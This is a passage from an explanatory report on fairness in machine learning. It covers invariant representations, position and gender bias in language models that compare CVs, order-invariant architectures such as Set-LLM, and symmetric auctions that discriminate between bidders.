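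With more than two outcomes, the last conflict has exceptions. In *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, Benger and Ligett give the general condition for the conflict: the outcome depends on the group, and every combination of group, outcome and score can occur. That condition fails when applicants can be unsuitable, good or excellent, and a score reveals only whether they are unsuitable. If the same share of suitable women and suitable men are excellent, this score satisfies equalized odds and means the same thing in both groups, even if more women than men are suitable.

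Benger and Ligett also study partial compliance. They measure the departure from equalized odds by how much information the score gives about the group once the outcome is known, and the departure from calibration by how much information the group gives about the outcome once the score is known. When the features determine the group, the best achievable combinations form a smooth curve, so a developer can depart a little from both criteria instead of choosing one. When the features do not determine the group, perfect calibration by group may be impossible. For example, the blind model without a proxy predicted 0.4 for everyone when the groups' true rates were 0.2 and 0.6.

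A later stage of a model that uses only the representation cannot increase the departure from equalized odds, but it may not be able to repair calibration. A developer who receives class-conditionally invariant features cannot report calibrated scores of 80% for shortlisted women and 57% for shortlisted men without knowing each applicant's sex. Adding recorded sex to the second stage would fix the calibration, but the scores would no longer have the same distribution among equally suitable women and men.

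### Tests on census records and chest X-rays

Parikh and colleagues tested both forms of invariance on seven tasks. Five used tables of data to predict high incomes in the United States, high-level occupations in the Netherlands, violent crime in US communities, credit defaults in Taiwan and reoffending. The other two used chest X-rays to detect oedema (fluid in the lungs) and an enlarged heart. The protected attribute was race for reoffending, the Black share of the population for crime and sex for the other five tasks.

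Their main method, fair normalizing flows, estimates how the features are distributed in each group and learns a transformation that makes those distributions more alike. In the main comparison, the researchers widened the difference in outcome rates between groups by removing half of the positive examples from the group with fewer of them. In the Dutch training data, this left 20% of women and 62% of men in high-level occupations. The table shows the results for this dataset. AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.50.

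| Dutch census | Ordinary training | Marginal invariance | Class-conditional invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for occupation | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Equalized odds gap | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Calibration gap | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| AUROC for sex, everyone | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| AUROC for sex, same outcome | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Marginal invariance nearly eliminated the difference in selection rates, but the difference in error rates grew sixfold. The average predicted probability was 22 percentage points too high for women and 22 too low for men. Among people with the same outcome, a probe could identify sex slightly better than before. The ordinary model was also poorly calibrated, which is unsurprising because sex was not one of its inputs either.

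The artificial removal of examples does not explain most of this pattern. On the original Dutch data, where the outcome rates were 33% and 63%, marginal invariance still produced an equalized odds gap of 0.27 and an AUROC of 0.71.

Parikh and colleagues connect the loss of accuracy to the error-sum bound. None of their 2,040 evaluations fell below the bound, but many were well above it. On the original Dutch data, the error rates under marginal invariance added up to about 70%, while the bound was only about 30%. A better method might therefore lose less accuracy. In one test on the altered data, aligning only the final scores instead of all the features gave an AUROC of 0.81 instead of 0.71, with a similar parity gap and an equalized odds gap of 0.26.

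The other five tables gave less extreme results. Marginal invariance lowered AUROC by between 0.07 and 0.19. It widened the equalized odds gap in four of them, but narrowed it from 0.15 to 0.11 for reoffending. Class-conditional invariance lowered AUROC by at most 0.03 and narrowed the equalized odds gap in all but the crime data, which had few examples in one of the groups.

It is uncertain how much class-conditional invariance helps. In the main results for US incomes, it reduced the equalized odds gap from 0.28 to 0.08, but the appendix lists individual runs on the same data with gaps between 0.41 and 0.48. For the Dutch data, the listed runs have gaps of 0.06 or 0.07, slightly larger than with ordinary training.

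The choice of threshold can also change the conclusion. On US income data, marginal invariance widened the equalized odds gap from 0.28 to 0.40 at a threshold chosen to balance the two kinds of error. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it narrowed the gap from 0.39 to 0.06, because the model classified few people in either group as high earners.

On the X-rays, both forms of invariance reduced AUROC by only about 0.01. Marginal invariance reduced the equalized odds gap from 0.10 to 0.05 for oedema and from 0.09 to 0.05 for an enlarged heart, but the calibration gap between the sexes rose from 0.01 to 0.10 for oedema and to 0.07 for an enlarged heart. Class-conditional invariance reduced the equalized odds gap further, to 0.02 for oedema and 0.01 for an enlarged heart, and increased the calibration gap slightly less.

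The results may be milder partly because the groups' outcome rates were closer. For example, about 20% of women's X-rays and 31% of men's showed oedema. Moderate marginal invariance also worked better for equalized odds than high marginal invariance. The gaps for the two conditions of equalized odds were 0.02 and 0.01 at about half strength, but both were 0.05 at the highest strength tested. The ordinary model's selection rates probably differed by more than the outcome rates justified, so a partial correction helped, while a stronger one overcorrected.

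None of these features was exactly invariant. After marginal alignment, the best probe identified the protected attribute with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.58 on the tabular data and 0.62 to 0.64 on the X-rays. Exact invariance might therefore have greater drawbacks than these experiments show.

Popular adversarial methods, which train a network to defeat a second network that tries to recover the attribute, removed even less group information. A probe could still identify sex from the X-ray features they produced with an AUROC of about 0.95. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have found benefits from "invariance" because their methods left much of the group information in place.

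### When outcome rates change

The distribution of features within a group is a mixture of the distributions for suitable and unsuitable people:

P(z | group) = π P(z | suitable, group) + (1 − π) P(z | unsuitable, group)

If π changes in one group, the mixture changes too, so marginal invariance can fail even though the model is the same. Class-conditional invariance depends on the two distributions on the right, not on their proportions, so it still holds when outcome rates change, provided that the features of suitable and unsuitable people in each group are distributed as before.

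Parikh and colleagues tested this by training models on data in which the groups had equal outcome rates, then increasing the difference between those rates in the test data. At the largest difference, the demographic parity gap under marginal invariance had risen from 0.02 to 0.19. Under class-conditional invariance, the equalized odds gap fell from 0.05 to 0.03, while the demographic parity gap rose with the difference in outcome rates, from 0.01 to 0.32.

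The proviso matters in medicine, where people with the same diagnosis can have very different illnesses. Suppose a disease tends to be severe in women and mild in men. Class-conditional invariance forces the features of sick women and sick men to have the same distribution, so the same feature value may stand for a severe case in a woman and a mild one in a man. A doctor who used the features to decide whom to treat first could make worse decisions, even if the model detected the disease equally well in both sexes.

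### Equal results through recognising the group

Developers can also pursue demographic parity without requiring invariant features, by penalising differences in selection rates during training. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, found that networks trained this way relied more on the protected attribute.

Researchers trained networks on photographs of celebrities to predict one label, such as "smiling", with a penalty for unequal rates of positive predictions between people with and without a second, protected label, such as "male". For each of 72 pairs of labels, they trained 12 networks with different penalties, then tested how accurately a linear classifier could recover the protected label from each network's last layer. In 71 pairs, recovery tended to improve as the penalty grew, and in 62 the relationship was statistically significant.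 When the networks predicted "attractive" and the protected label was sex, accuracy in recovering sex rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%.

The likely reason is that equal selection rates often require a lower threshold for one group. A network that does not receive the person's sex can apply different thresholds only if it infers sex from the photograph. Lohaus and colleagues built a network that did this openly. One output, f(x), scored the person for the task and another, g(x), estimated their group. They combined the two as

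F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂

Since g(x) is close to 0 for one group and 1 for the other, a₁ raises or lowers one group's scores relative to the other's. Both outputs are weighted sums of the same features, so their combination is equivalent to a single ordinary output layer, and inspecting the architecture alone would not reveal the adjustment. On some tasks, this network closely reproduced the decisions of networks trained with a fairness penalty. The researchers could also identify people whom the penalised network rejected but would have accepted if their apparent sex had been different.

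Later theory supports this explanation. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, describe a result by Divol and Gaucher about models that do not receive the protected attribute. Under demographic parity, the most accurate such model relies on two quantities. One is the predicted outcome η(x) that it would give without a fairness constraint. The other is a measure of which group the person's features suggest:

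Δ(x) = P(man | x)/P(man) − P(woman | x)/P(woman)

With equal numbers of women and men, someone whose features indicate a 90% chance of being a man has Δ = 0.9/0.5 − 0.1/0.5 = 1.6. If the features suggest neither sex, Δ is 0 and the prediction stays the same. Otherwise, the method matches people with positive and negative values of Δ and gives both the prediction

(|Δ₂|η₁ + |Δ₁|η₂)/(|Δ₁| + |Δ₂|)

Suppose the first person has η₁ = 0.7 and Δ₁ = 1.6, and the second has η₂ = 0.3 and Δ₂ = −0.4. Both receive a prediction of 0.38. The first person's prediction falls by 0.32, while the second's rises by only 0.08, because the second person's features are weaker evidence of their sex. The best blind model with equal results adjusts people's predictions according to how male or female they appear. Guessing each person's sex and correcting the score based on that guess generally does not produce parity.

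Lohaus and colleagues do not expect the last layer of a network trained for invariant features to contain the attribute, since such training aims to remove it. They leave open whether earlier layers use it. The shortlisting example shows that earlier layers sometimes must, because making the last layer invariant can require treating equally unsuitable women and men differently.

### Features intended for every later decision

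*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that no useful set of features can guarantee that every possible decision rule will be fair for every pool of applicants. A company that erased sex from its applicants' features once and reused those features for every vacancy would need this guarantee to be sure its decisions were fair, because a manager who wanted to discriminate might choose the decision rule.

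For demographic parity, the proof starts with any decision rule that does not give everyone the same answer. Some possible woman and some possible man must then receive different answers. If half of the applicants are like that woman and the other half are like that man, the rule accepts everyone of one sex and rejects everyone of the other. Only features that are identical for all applicants avoid this problem, and such features are useless for hiring.

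Such an applicant pool is extreme, but real pools do differ between jobs, branches and years. A change in which women or men apply can break demographic parity, but a change in their numbers alone does not, because the criterion compares rates within each group. Lechner and colleagues accept that features can guarantee demographic parity for a known, fixed population, the setting most work on fair representations assumes.

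Equalized odds is harder to guarantee because it also depends on the task. Suppose a company uses one set of features to fill jobs in sales and accounting, and the same people apply for both. Lechner and colleagues proved that, unless women and men are equally likely to be suitable for each job, no set of features can allow perfect predictions for both jobs and also guarantee that every decision rule using those features satisfies equalized odds for both. The result assumes that the jobs have different requirements and that some applicants are suitable for both or neither.

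To see why, we can divide the applicants into people suitable for both jobs, for sales only, for accounting only and for neither. If the features perfectly predict who is suitable for accounting, a manager could use those predictions to choose sales staff. This rule must satisfy equalized odds for sales, so the same share of women and men must be suitable for accounting, both among people suitable for sales and among people unsuitable for it. Swapping the jobs gives two more conditions. If all four kinds of applicant exist, the four conditions together require each kind to make up the same share of women as of men, so the two sexes must have equal suitability rates for each job.

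Checking each set of features separately does not guarantee fair decisions either. Lechner and colleagues show that two sets of features can each make discrimination impossible when used alone, yet allow complete discrimination when combined. A supplier who certifies one set as fair therefore cannot guarantee that decisions will stay fair if a customer adds other features.

### Where invariance can help

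An ordinary network often stores more information about a group than its task requires. In the X-ray experiments, a probe could identify sex from the ordinary network's features with an AUROC of 0.98, even among patients with the same diagnosis. Class-conditional invariance reduced the AUROC to about 0.6, with almost no loss in diagnostic accuracy.

A network can use unnecessary group information as a shortcut. Suppose that most of the men in a hospital's training data came from a ward for seriously ill patients. The network might learn to treat signs that a patient is male as evidence of disease, which would cause errors at a hospital where men and women are equally ill. Class-conditional invariance removes this clue, because the features no longer reveal sex among patients with the same diagnosis. Parikh and colleagues recommend removing only the group information that isn't needed for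 accurate and fair prediction. They advise against marginal invariance unless the groups have nearly equal outcome rates, and see no reason to prefer it to the class-conditional form.

Biased records may be such a reason. The error-sum bound, equalized odds and calibration all treat the recorded outcome as the truth. In the shortlisting example, the records describe 50 of 100 women and 25 of 100 men as suitable. Suppose that 50 of the men are suitable, but supervisors have unfairly marked down half of them. If the company shortlists the 50 women and all 50 suitable men, the records show 25 errors, the minimum under demographic parity, even though the company has made none.

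A model that reproduced the biased records perfectly would satisfy equalized odds, because its decisions would match the records in both groups. It would also reject 25 suitable men. Class-conditional invariance cannot correct this bias, because it compares people who have the same recorded outcome, and those outcomes are biased. Marginal invariance does not use the recorded outcomes, so it can at least require equal selection rates.

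However, it cannot ensure that the company chooses the right men. If the supervisors marked men down at random, a model trained on their records could still learn which men are more likely to be suitable. If they mainly marked down men who had taken career breaks, the model would rank those men too low, and equal selection rates would give the extra places to other men. The company would also need evidence from outside the records that women and men are equally suitable, because the same records could arise without any bias.

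## Can a language model be made indifferent to the order of candidates?

A large language model that compares applicants receives the job description and the CVs as one text, so one CV has to come first. A network built on the *Deep Sets* design would give the same result for any order of the CVs, but a standard language model may choose differently when the order changes, a tendency researchers call position bias.

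### How strong position bias is

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 language models pairs of CVs for 70 professions and asked which candidate was better qualified. The models chose the CV listed first in 63.5% of cases. This preference was statistically significant in 21 models, while the other tended to choose the second CV.

The CVs in each pair were of similar quality, so the models may only have been breaking ties. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) gives a way to distinguish a tie from a distorted preference. Suppose a model scores CV a at 5 and CV b at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. It always chooses the first CV, which looks like a tie. But if we add random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction to the first CV's score, b wins 62.5% of the time across the two orders. Yin and colleagues made three small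 models' choices more random in this way. In one case, a model whose usual choice depended on the order favoured one CV over the other by 1.5 to 1. List order can therefore lead a model to select the candidate it would otherwise rank lower.

Newer models vary widely in position bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as judges of pairs of chatbot answers. They measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the answer shown first. It was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Two of the most biased judges gave almost the same verdicts when they repeated the test, so asking the same question again does not reveal the bias.

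This measure can also miss a bias that changes direction. The models that Yin and colleagues tested tended to favour the first of two strong CVs but the second of two weak ones, and averaging could cancel these preferences out. Counting how often a verdict changes after a swap avoids this problem. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), where eight models compared chatbot answers that contained advertising, 31.4% of verdicts were inconsistent on average, and even the best model had a rate of 24.4%. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 gave inconsistent verdicts on 55.6% of pairs in one dataset.

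A model that does well on one task may do badly on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 4.1 points in the tests by Norman and colleagues. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), on a dataset of text summaries, it chose the second position in 794 of the 795 pairs where it chose the same position in both orders. With long lists, models tend to favor early positions. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested lists of up to 160 options and found that reversing the options' index numbers did not remove this preference, so the models were responding mainly to the order itself.

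*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that inconsistent verdicts are a poor guide to a judge's quality, because they often come from the comparisons that matter least for recovering the overall ranking. That is reassuring for someone who ranks chatbots over thousands of comparisons, but when two finalists for a job are similar in quality, the order in which they are listed may decide who gets it.

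### Where order enters a transformer

Almost all language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Its layers update these numbers by a calculation called attention:

new features of token i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ

Here vⱼ is the information that token j supplies, and the weight Aᵢⱼ depends on how well tokens i and j match. A sum is the same in any order, so attention alone would treat a CV as an unordered bag of words. Two further components supply the order:

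- Position encodings tell the network where each token is. In the most common kind, the match between two tokens depends on the distance between them and tends to weaken as that distance grows. Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, point out that this weakens the link between a job description at the start of the text and the last few CVs.
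- The causal mask lets each token receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. The features of the second CV can therefore depend on the first CV, but not the other way round.

Making only the position encoding or only the attention mask independent of the candidates' order is not enough. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Cheng, Zhang and Qiu, 2026) tested LLaVA, a model that accepts images as well as text, on 75 questions about images, each with four possible answers listed in all 24 orders. LLaVA gave the same answer in every order for 49% of the questions. This share fell to 20% when only the position encoding was changed, so that it was tied to each option's content instead of its place in the list, and to 27% when only the mask was made independent of order. Changing both raised it to 96%.

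### How Set-LLM treats a list as a set

*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) redesigns both components so that a language model can process ordinary text but is unaffected by the order of the items in a list. The developer marks which parts of the input form a set.

Every item in the set starts at the same position number. If a job description takes up positions 0 to 99, each CV starts at position 100, wherever it is in the list. The words within a CV still have consecutive numbers, so the model can use their order. The text after the CVs starts at a number that depends on the CVs' total length, which is the same in any order.

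The new mask lets tokens in the prompt receive information from later tokens as well as earlier ones, but blocks attention between different CVs. Without this block, the model could mix up their contents. Suppose one list contains the items "Anna strong" and "Ben weak", and another contains "Anna weak" and "Ben strong". In both, the names have the first position number and the descriptions have the second. A network that let every token attend to every other could not match the descriptions to the names.

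The model can still compare candidates because the tokens after the list receive information from all the CVs. The job description's tokens also receive this information and can pass it on to the CVs in later layers.

The proof that the result is exactly invariant works through one attention layer. Let X be the table of token features, with one row per token, and let P be the rearrangement of its rows that results from reordering the CVs.

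1. Each token keeps its position number, so the features are the same but in a different order: X becomes PX.
2. The match between two tokens depends only on their features, so the table of match scores, Z, has its rows and columns rearranged in the same way: Z becomes PZPᵀ.
3. Two tokens from the same CV are still in the same CV, and two tokens from different CVs are still in different ones. The mask M therefore becomes PMPᵀ.
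4. The attention weights A depend only on Z and M, so they become PAPᵀ. If W is the layer's table of trained weights, its output is (PAPᵀ)(PX)W = P(AXW), which is the original output with its rows rearranged.

Each layer is therefore equivariant. The model produces its answer from tokens after the list, which stay in place when the candidates are reordered, so the order does not affect the answer, whatever the trained weights are.

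Egressy and Stühmer adapted five small models and trained both the adapted and ordinary versions to answer multiple-choice questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, most with four options. The majority vote runs the ordinary model on every order of the options and picks the most frequent answer.

| | Ordinary, average order | Ordinary, correct in every order | Majority vote | Set-LLM |
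|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 56.3 | 26.9 | 60.2 | 65.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 83.5 | 64.3 | 85.6 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.6 | 21.9 | 57.2 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.2 | 53.1 | 76.4 | 75.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0 | 64.5 | 85.3 | 84.1 |

Set-LLM gives the same answer in every order, so it has only one accuracy figure. Across four datasets, it beat the ordinary model's average accuracy in 18 of 20 comparisons and the majority vote in 16. The three largest models did slightly better on ARC-Challenge with the majority vote, so Set-LLM's accuracy advantage may not extend to larger models. For Gemma 2B, the test took 365 seconds with Set-LLM, 358 with the ordinary model and 8,621 with the majority vote.

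The method requires access to the model's weights, since the model has to learn to work with the new positions and mask. The items must also be unnumbered, because numbering them 1, 2, 3 puts the order back into the text. Egressy and Stühmer removed the numbering from one dataset for this reason. Models can also prefer one label over another. When Rozado replaced names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", 12 of the 22 models significantly favoured A and two favoured B.

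Employers usually need to label the CVs, because a model cannot repeat a whole CV to say whom it has chosen. Du and Liu built a system for ranking CVs that draws labels at random during training, so that the model is less likely to learn to prefer particular labels. Their system also gives all CVs the same starting position and blocks most attention between them, but lets the first few tokens of each CV exchange information with the others. They still test the system for position and label bias and correct its scores afterwards.

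### Averaging over orders

The majority vote, like any average over all orders, needs no new training, but it takes n! runs for n CVs, which is more than 3.6 million for ten.

How the runs are combined also matters. In the example from Yin and colleagues, each CV wins once, so a vote ends in a tie. Averaging the scores gives 5.1 for a and 5.2 for b, which recovers the model's preference for b. If the company uses votes, it has to break ties at random, not by list order.

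A method that takes less computation uses only cyclic shifts, which repeatedly move the first CV to the end of the list. The lists ABC, BCA and CAB put each candidate in each position once, so ten CVs need only ten runs. If the model adds a fixed bonus for each position, every candidate receives the same total bonus and the average is exactly fair.

However, cyclic shifts do not remove effects that depend on a candidate's neighbours. Suppose a model scores a CV higher when it comes straight after a weak one, and C is weak. In the three lists above, A comes straight after C twice and B never does. If the company had started with ACB, the shifts would be ACB, CBA and BAC, and B would have that advantage instead. The starting order can therefore still decide who wins. The guarantee covers only changes within one set of shifts, and the possible orders of ten CVs form 362,880 such sets. With two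 CVs there is only one set, so cyclic shifts give the full guarantee.

The company could also ask the model to score each CV separately, so that the prompt contains no list of candidates whose order could matter. Du and Liu object that the model then has to process the job description again for every candidate and cannot compare one candidate with another.

### Can an ordinary model restore a standard order?

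A program can remove the original order by sorting the CVs before the model receives them. Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* that a simplified version of the standard architecture cannot do this sorting internally, however many layers it has.

In this task, the model receives a shuffled list and an exact description of the shuffle, and has to write the original list into a block of its internal features. This should be easier than sorting CVs, since the model does not have to work out the correct order.

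Suppose the list has three items. The input then has six positions, three for the description of the shuffle and three for the items. The restored list needs three consecutive positions, so its first item must be at position 4 or earlier. If the shuffle moved that item to the end, it is at position 6, and the causal mask prevents information from moving back to position 4. Every shuffle moves at least one item later than its proper place, so the same problem always arises.

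The proof covers transformers that consist only of attention layers with a causal mask, a design known as decoder-only. Real models also contain small networks between these layers, but those process each position separately and cannot send information backwards either. A more important restriction is that the proof requires the model to restore the whole list within its existing positions. A model can be indifferent to order without doing this, because the tokens after the list can use information from every item.

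Alur and colleagues found two ways around the result. Two layers are enough if the designer removes the causal mask. In an experiment with ten items, a trained model with the mask did no better than guessing, while the same model without it was almost perfect. Two layers are also enough with the mask if blank "scratch" tokens follow all the items, because the model can assemble the restored list there.

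Alur and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why models reason better when they can produce intermediate text. Some evidence suggests that producing intermediate text also reduces position bias. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer to each of the four positions in multiple-choice questions. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy varied by 8.1 percentage points between positions when it answered directly, but by only 1.5 when the prompt asked it to think step by step. Li and colleagues describe models trained for extended reasoning as nearly immune to position bias.

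However, their questions have correct answers that reasoning can find, which may not be true of a choice between two similar CVs. In Rozado's experiment, the reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 all significantly favoured the first CV. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied more between positions in Chinese (20.8 points) than in English (3.6 points). Reasoning can therefore reduce position bias, but it does not guarantee that order will have no effect.

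### Why rounding can break an exact symmetry

The proof for Set-LLM assumes that a computer adds numbers exactly. Cheng and colleagues tested what happens when it does not. They gave LLaVA shared starting positions and blocked attention between the answer options, without any further training. In exact arithmetic, this makes the model invariant to the order of the options. The table shows the percentage of the 75 questions for which LLaVA gave the same answer in all 24 orders:

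| | Ordinary 16-bit arithmetic | 32-bit arithmetic | 16-bit, additions in a fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.33 | 48.00 | 46.67 |
| Shared positions, separate options | 93.33 | 100 | 100 |

With ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the answers to five questions still depended on the order of the candidates, because rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. The 16-bit format that Cheng and colleagues used, bfloat16, stores only two or three significant digits and cannot represent odd numbers between 256 and 512. If a computer rounds after every step, 256 + 1 becomes 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256. But if it adds the two 1s first, it gets 2, and 256 + 2 is 258.

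Attention adds up information from many tokens. When the options change places, the computer may add the same terms in a different order and get a slightly different total. Later layers can enlarge this difference, which may change the answer if two options have almost the same score.

With 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding errors were far smaller and all 75 answers were consistent. The probabilities still differed, by less than one part in a million, so an extremely close decision could in principle change. Egressy and Stühmer also used 32-bit arithmetic for every test and saw no inconsistencies, so their running times don't show how much time it adds compared with 16-bit arithmetic.

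Cheng and colleagues removed the remaining differences by fixing the order of the additions. Their program calculates a code from each option's content, computes attention in the order of these codes, and returns the results to their original places. LLaVA's probabilities were then identical for every order of the options, even in 16-bit arithmetic. The same step did not help the original model, because its positions and mask still depended on the order of the list.

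A company that promises applicants exact indifference to order therefore has to control the model's arithmetic as well as its architecture. Cheng and colleagues kept ordinary 16-bit arithmetic in their wider tests because it suits more situations. Average consistency across three models and eight tasks rose from 73.2% to 97.4%, a large improvement but not an exact guarantee.

A model that gives the same answer in every order can still be wrong. The redesigned LLaVA answered 38.67% of the 75 questions correctly in every order, up from 17.33% for the original, but its average accuracy was about the same. Cheng and colleagues then trained the redesigned models to imitate the original models' answers, which raised average accuracy across all the tasks from 63.3% to 66.2%.

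### What the model loses and what can still influence it

Blocking attention between items can remove useful information. In one set of tests, Cheng and colleagues treated an image and the question about it as two items whose order should not matter. Accuracy fell by 7 to 23 percentage points when neither item could attend to the other. Letting each attend to the other recovered much of the loss in most cases. This design is still symmetric because both items have the same access.

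Order invariance itself also limits what a model can do. The model cannot apply a rule such as "first come, first served" if the order of the list is the only record of who came first, and it cannot follow an instruction about "the second candidate". The steps of a procedure and the messages in a conversation also depend on their order, so a developer should not mark them as a set. If the order records a fact that matters, the developer can write that fact into each item, for example by adding the date of arrival to each application.

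The guarantee covers the order of the texts, not how the model responds to their content. Rozado's experiment presented each pair of CVs twice, swapping a male and a female name between them. All 22 models favoured candidates with female names, who were chosen in 56.9% of the comparisons. Adding pronouns such as "she/her" or "he/him" after a candidate's name also slightly raised the chance of selection. A model indifferent to order could still have these preferences. Yin and colleagues found that order usually had a stronger effect than gender in the models they tested, so removing position bias may remove the larger distortion but leave the gender bias in place.

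Dialect, style and length can also affect the result. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier findings that language models favour their own answers, possibly because they favour any text they can easily predict, and that they give lower scores to text in less widely used languages. An applicant whose CV was written by the same model that the employer uses for screening might therefore have an advantage wherever the CV appears in the order. Length seems to matter less than it once did. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the verdict in any of their 21 judges, though they tested chatbot answers, not CVs.

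## Do symmetric rules stay fair when participants act strategically?

Earlier sections could treat a model's inputs as given, because an applicant's CV is the same whichever model processes it. But participants who know how a rule works can choose what to submit, and they may not all choose the same way. Auctions are a good test because every bidder chooses a bid with the rule in mind.

A sealed-bid auction is symmetric if the highest bid wins whenever it reaches a minimum called the reserve price, and payments depend on the bids but not on who made them. Two bidders who swapped bids would also swap results, so the rule is equivariant. The usual formats are symmetric, including the first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, and the second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid.

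### Why a seller would want to use identity

*Discrimination via Symmetric Auctions* (Deb and Pai, 2017) gives an example with one item and two buyers. Buyer 1's value for the item is equally likely to be anything between 2 and 4, and buyer 2's is equally likely to be anything between 1 and 2. The seller knows the ranges but not the exact values.

In a second-price auction, both buyers do best by bidding their true values. Buyer 1 always wins and pays buyer 2's value, which is 1.5 on average. A reserve price of 2 raises the revenue to 2, and no other common reserve does better. To earn more, the seller has to make buyer 1 risk losing to buyer 2.

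The optimal auction, which the economist Roger Myerson worked out in 1981, does this by converting each buyer's value v into a "virtual value":

v − (1 − F(v))/f(v)

F(v) is the probability that this buyer's value is below v, and f(v) is the probability density at v. The formula gives virtual values of 2v − 4 for buyer 1 and 2v − 2 for buyer 2, and the item goes to the buyer with the higher virtual value, if it is not negative. If buyer 1's value is 2.5 and buyer 2's is 1.8, their virtual values are 1 and 1.6, so buyer 2 wins. Buyer 2 wins a quarter of the time, although buyer 1 always values the item more. Average revenue rises to 2.17.

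This reasoning assumes a fixed set of bidders. Jehiel and Lamy, in *Discrimination in Procurement Auctions*, find that when bidders choose whether to take part and there are many potential entrants, the seller should treat entrants from different groups alike and discriminate only against incumbents, if there are any.

### How a symmetric auction can discriminate

The optimal auction uses identity openly, since it scores a value of 2 as 0 for buyer 1 but as 2 for buyer 2. Deb and Pai show that a symmetric auction can produce the same winners and average payments. The seller designs the payments so that each buyer's best strategy is to bid their virtual value. Buyer 1's bids are then spread evenly between 0 and 4, and buyer 2's between 0 and 2.

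A buyer who bids 2 must pay 2.5 on average if they are buyer 1, but only 0.75 if they are buyer 2. The payment rule cannot ask who is bidding, but it can use the rival's bid. For a bid b of up to 2, the rule is:

- If the rival bids 1 or more, the bidder receives b/2.
- If the rival bids less than 1, the bidder pays 5b/2 + b²/4.

Someone who bids 2 therefore either receives 1 or pays 6. The two buyers face different rivals, so these outcomes are not equally likely for both:

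| For a bid of 2 | Buyer 1 | Buyer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival bids below 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Average payment | ½ × 6 − ½ × 1 = 2.5 | ¼ × 6 − ¾ × 1 = 0.75 |
| Chance of winning | 1 | 1/2 |
| Average payment per win | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Buyer 1 pays more partly because buyer 1 wins more often with a bid of 2. But buyer 1 also pays 1 more per win than buyer 2 at every bid up to 2. Only buyer 1 bids more than 2, and those bids cost a flat 2.5. The rule would pass a flip test, because exchanging the names on the bids changes nothing. The difference in payments comes entirely from the competition each buyer faces.

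The general theorem covers any rule that turns each buyer's value into a score, never lowers the score as the value rises, and gives the item to the buyer with the highest score. The scores can include a subsidy for a favoured group. A symmetric auction can reproduce any such rule unless two buyers have the same distribution of scores and would have to pay different average amounts at the same score.

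Suppose one buyer's value lies between 0 and 1 and another's between 1 and 2, again with every value equally likely, and the seller wants to add exactly 1 to the first buyer's bid. Both scores are then spread evenly between 1 and 2. This subsidy would require charging the two buyers different amounts on average, but no symmetric payment rule can do that because each buyer faces the same competition. A symmetric auction could reproduce a subsidy slightly above or below 1.

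The theorem assumes a single item and risk-neutral buyers whose values are independent. Buyers must know the distribution of their rivals' values and settle on the equilibrium the seller intends, although the auction may have others. Payments match the target only on average. In the example, buyer 2 may have to pay 6 for an item worth 2, and a bidder who bids 0.4 and loses to a bid of 0.8 still pays 1.04. Real bidders might refuse to take part on such terms.

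### Further rules that limit the seller

Deb and Pai suggest forbidding the seller to charge or pay losers. In their example, buyer 2 wins half as often as buyer 1 with the same bid of up to 2. If only winners paid, buyer 2's average payment would have to be half of buyer 1's. The optimal auction requires average payments of 0.75 and 2.5, so the ban rules it out.

The ban alone is weak, because a slight change to how the lowest values are scored is usually enough to satisfy it. The resulting payments may include subsidies to winners, or prices above what the item is worth to them. Deb and Pai therefore also consider requiring winners to pay a positive amount, and requiring that nobody ever ends up worse off by taking part. Under the second requirement, the seller can no longer always maximise revenue.

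Tzamos and Wilkens (2014), in *The Value of Knowing Your Enemy*, also require that honest bidding be each bidder's best choice whatever the others bid, so the seller can no longer exploit what bidders expect of their rivals. The paper studies goods such as software, which the seller can copy for every buyer. In the worst case, an auction that uses bidders' identities earns more than any symmetric one by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of bidders.

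A symmetric rule can sometimes earn more by using the other bids to infer who each bidder is. Suppose the seller knows that one bidder values a copy at $2 and another at $1, but may not treat them differently by name. Any single price earns at most $2. Tzamos and Wilkens give a symmetric rule that earns $3. If the bids are $2 and $1, each bidder gets a copy and pays their own bid. If both bid $2, each gets a copy for $1. For any other bids, nobody gets a copy. Neither bidder can gain by lying.

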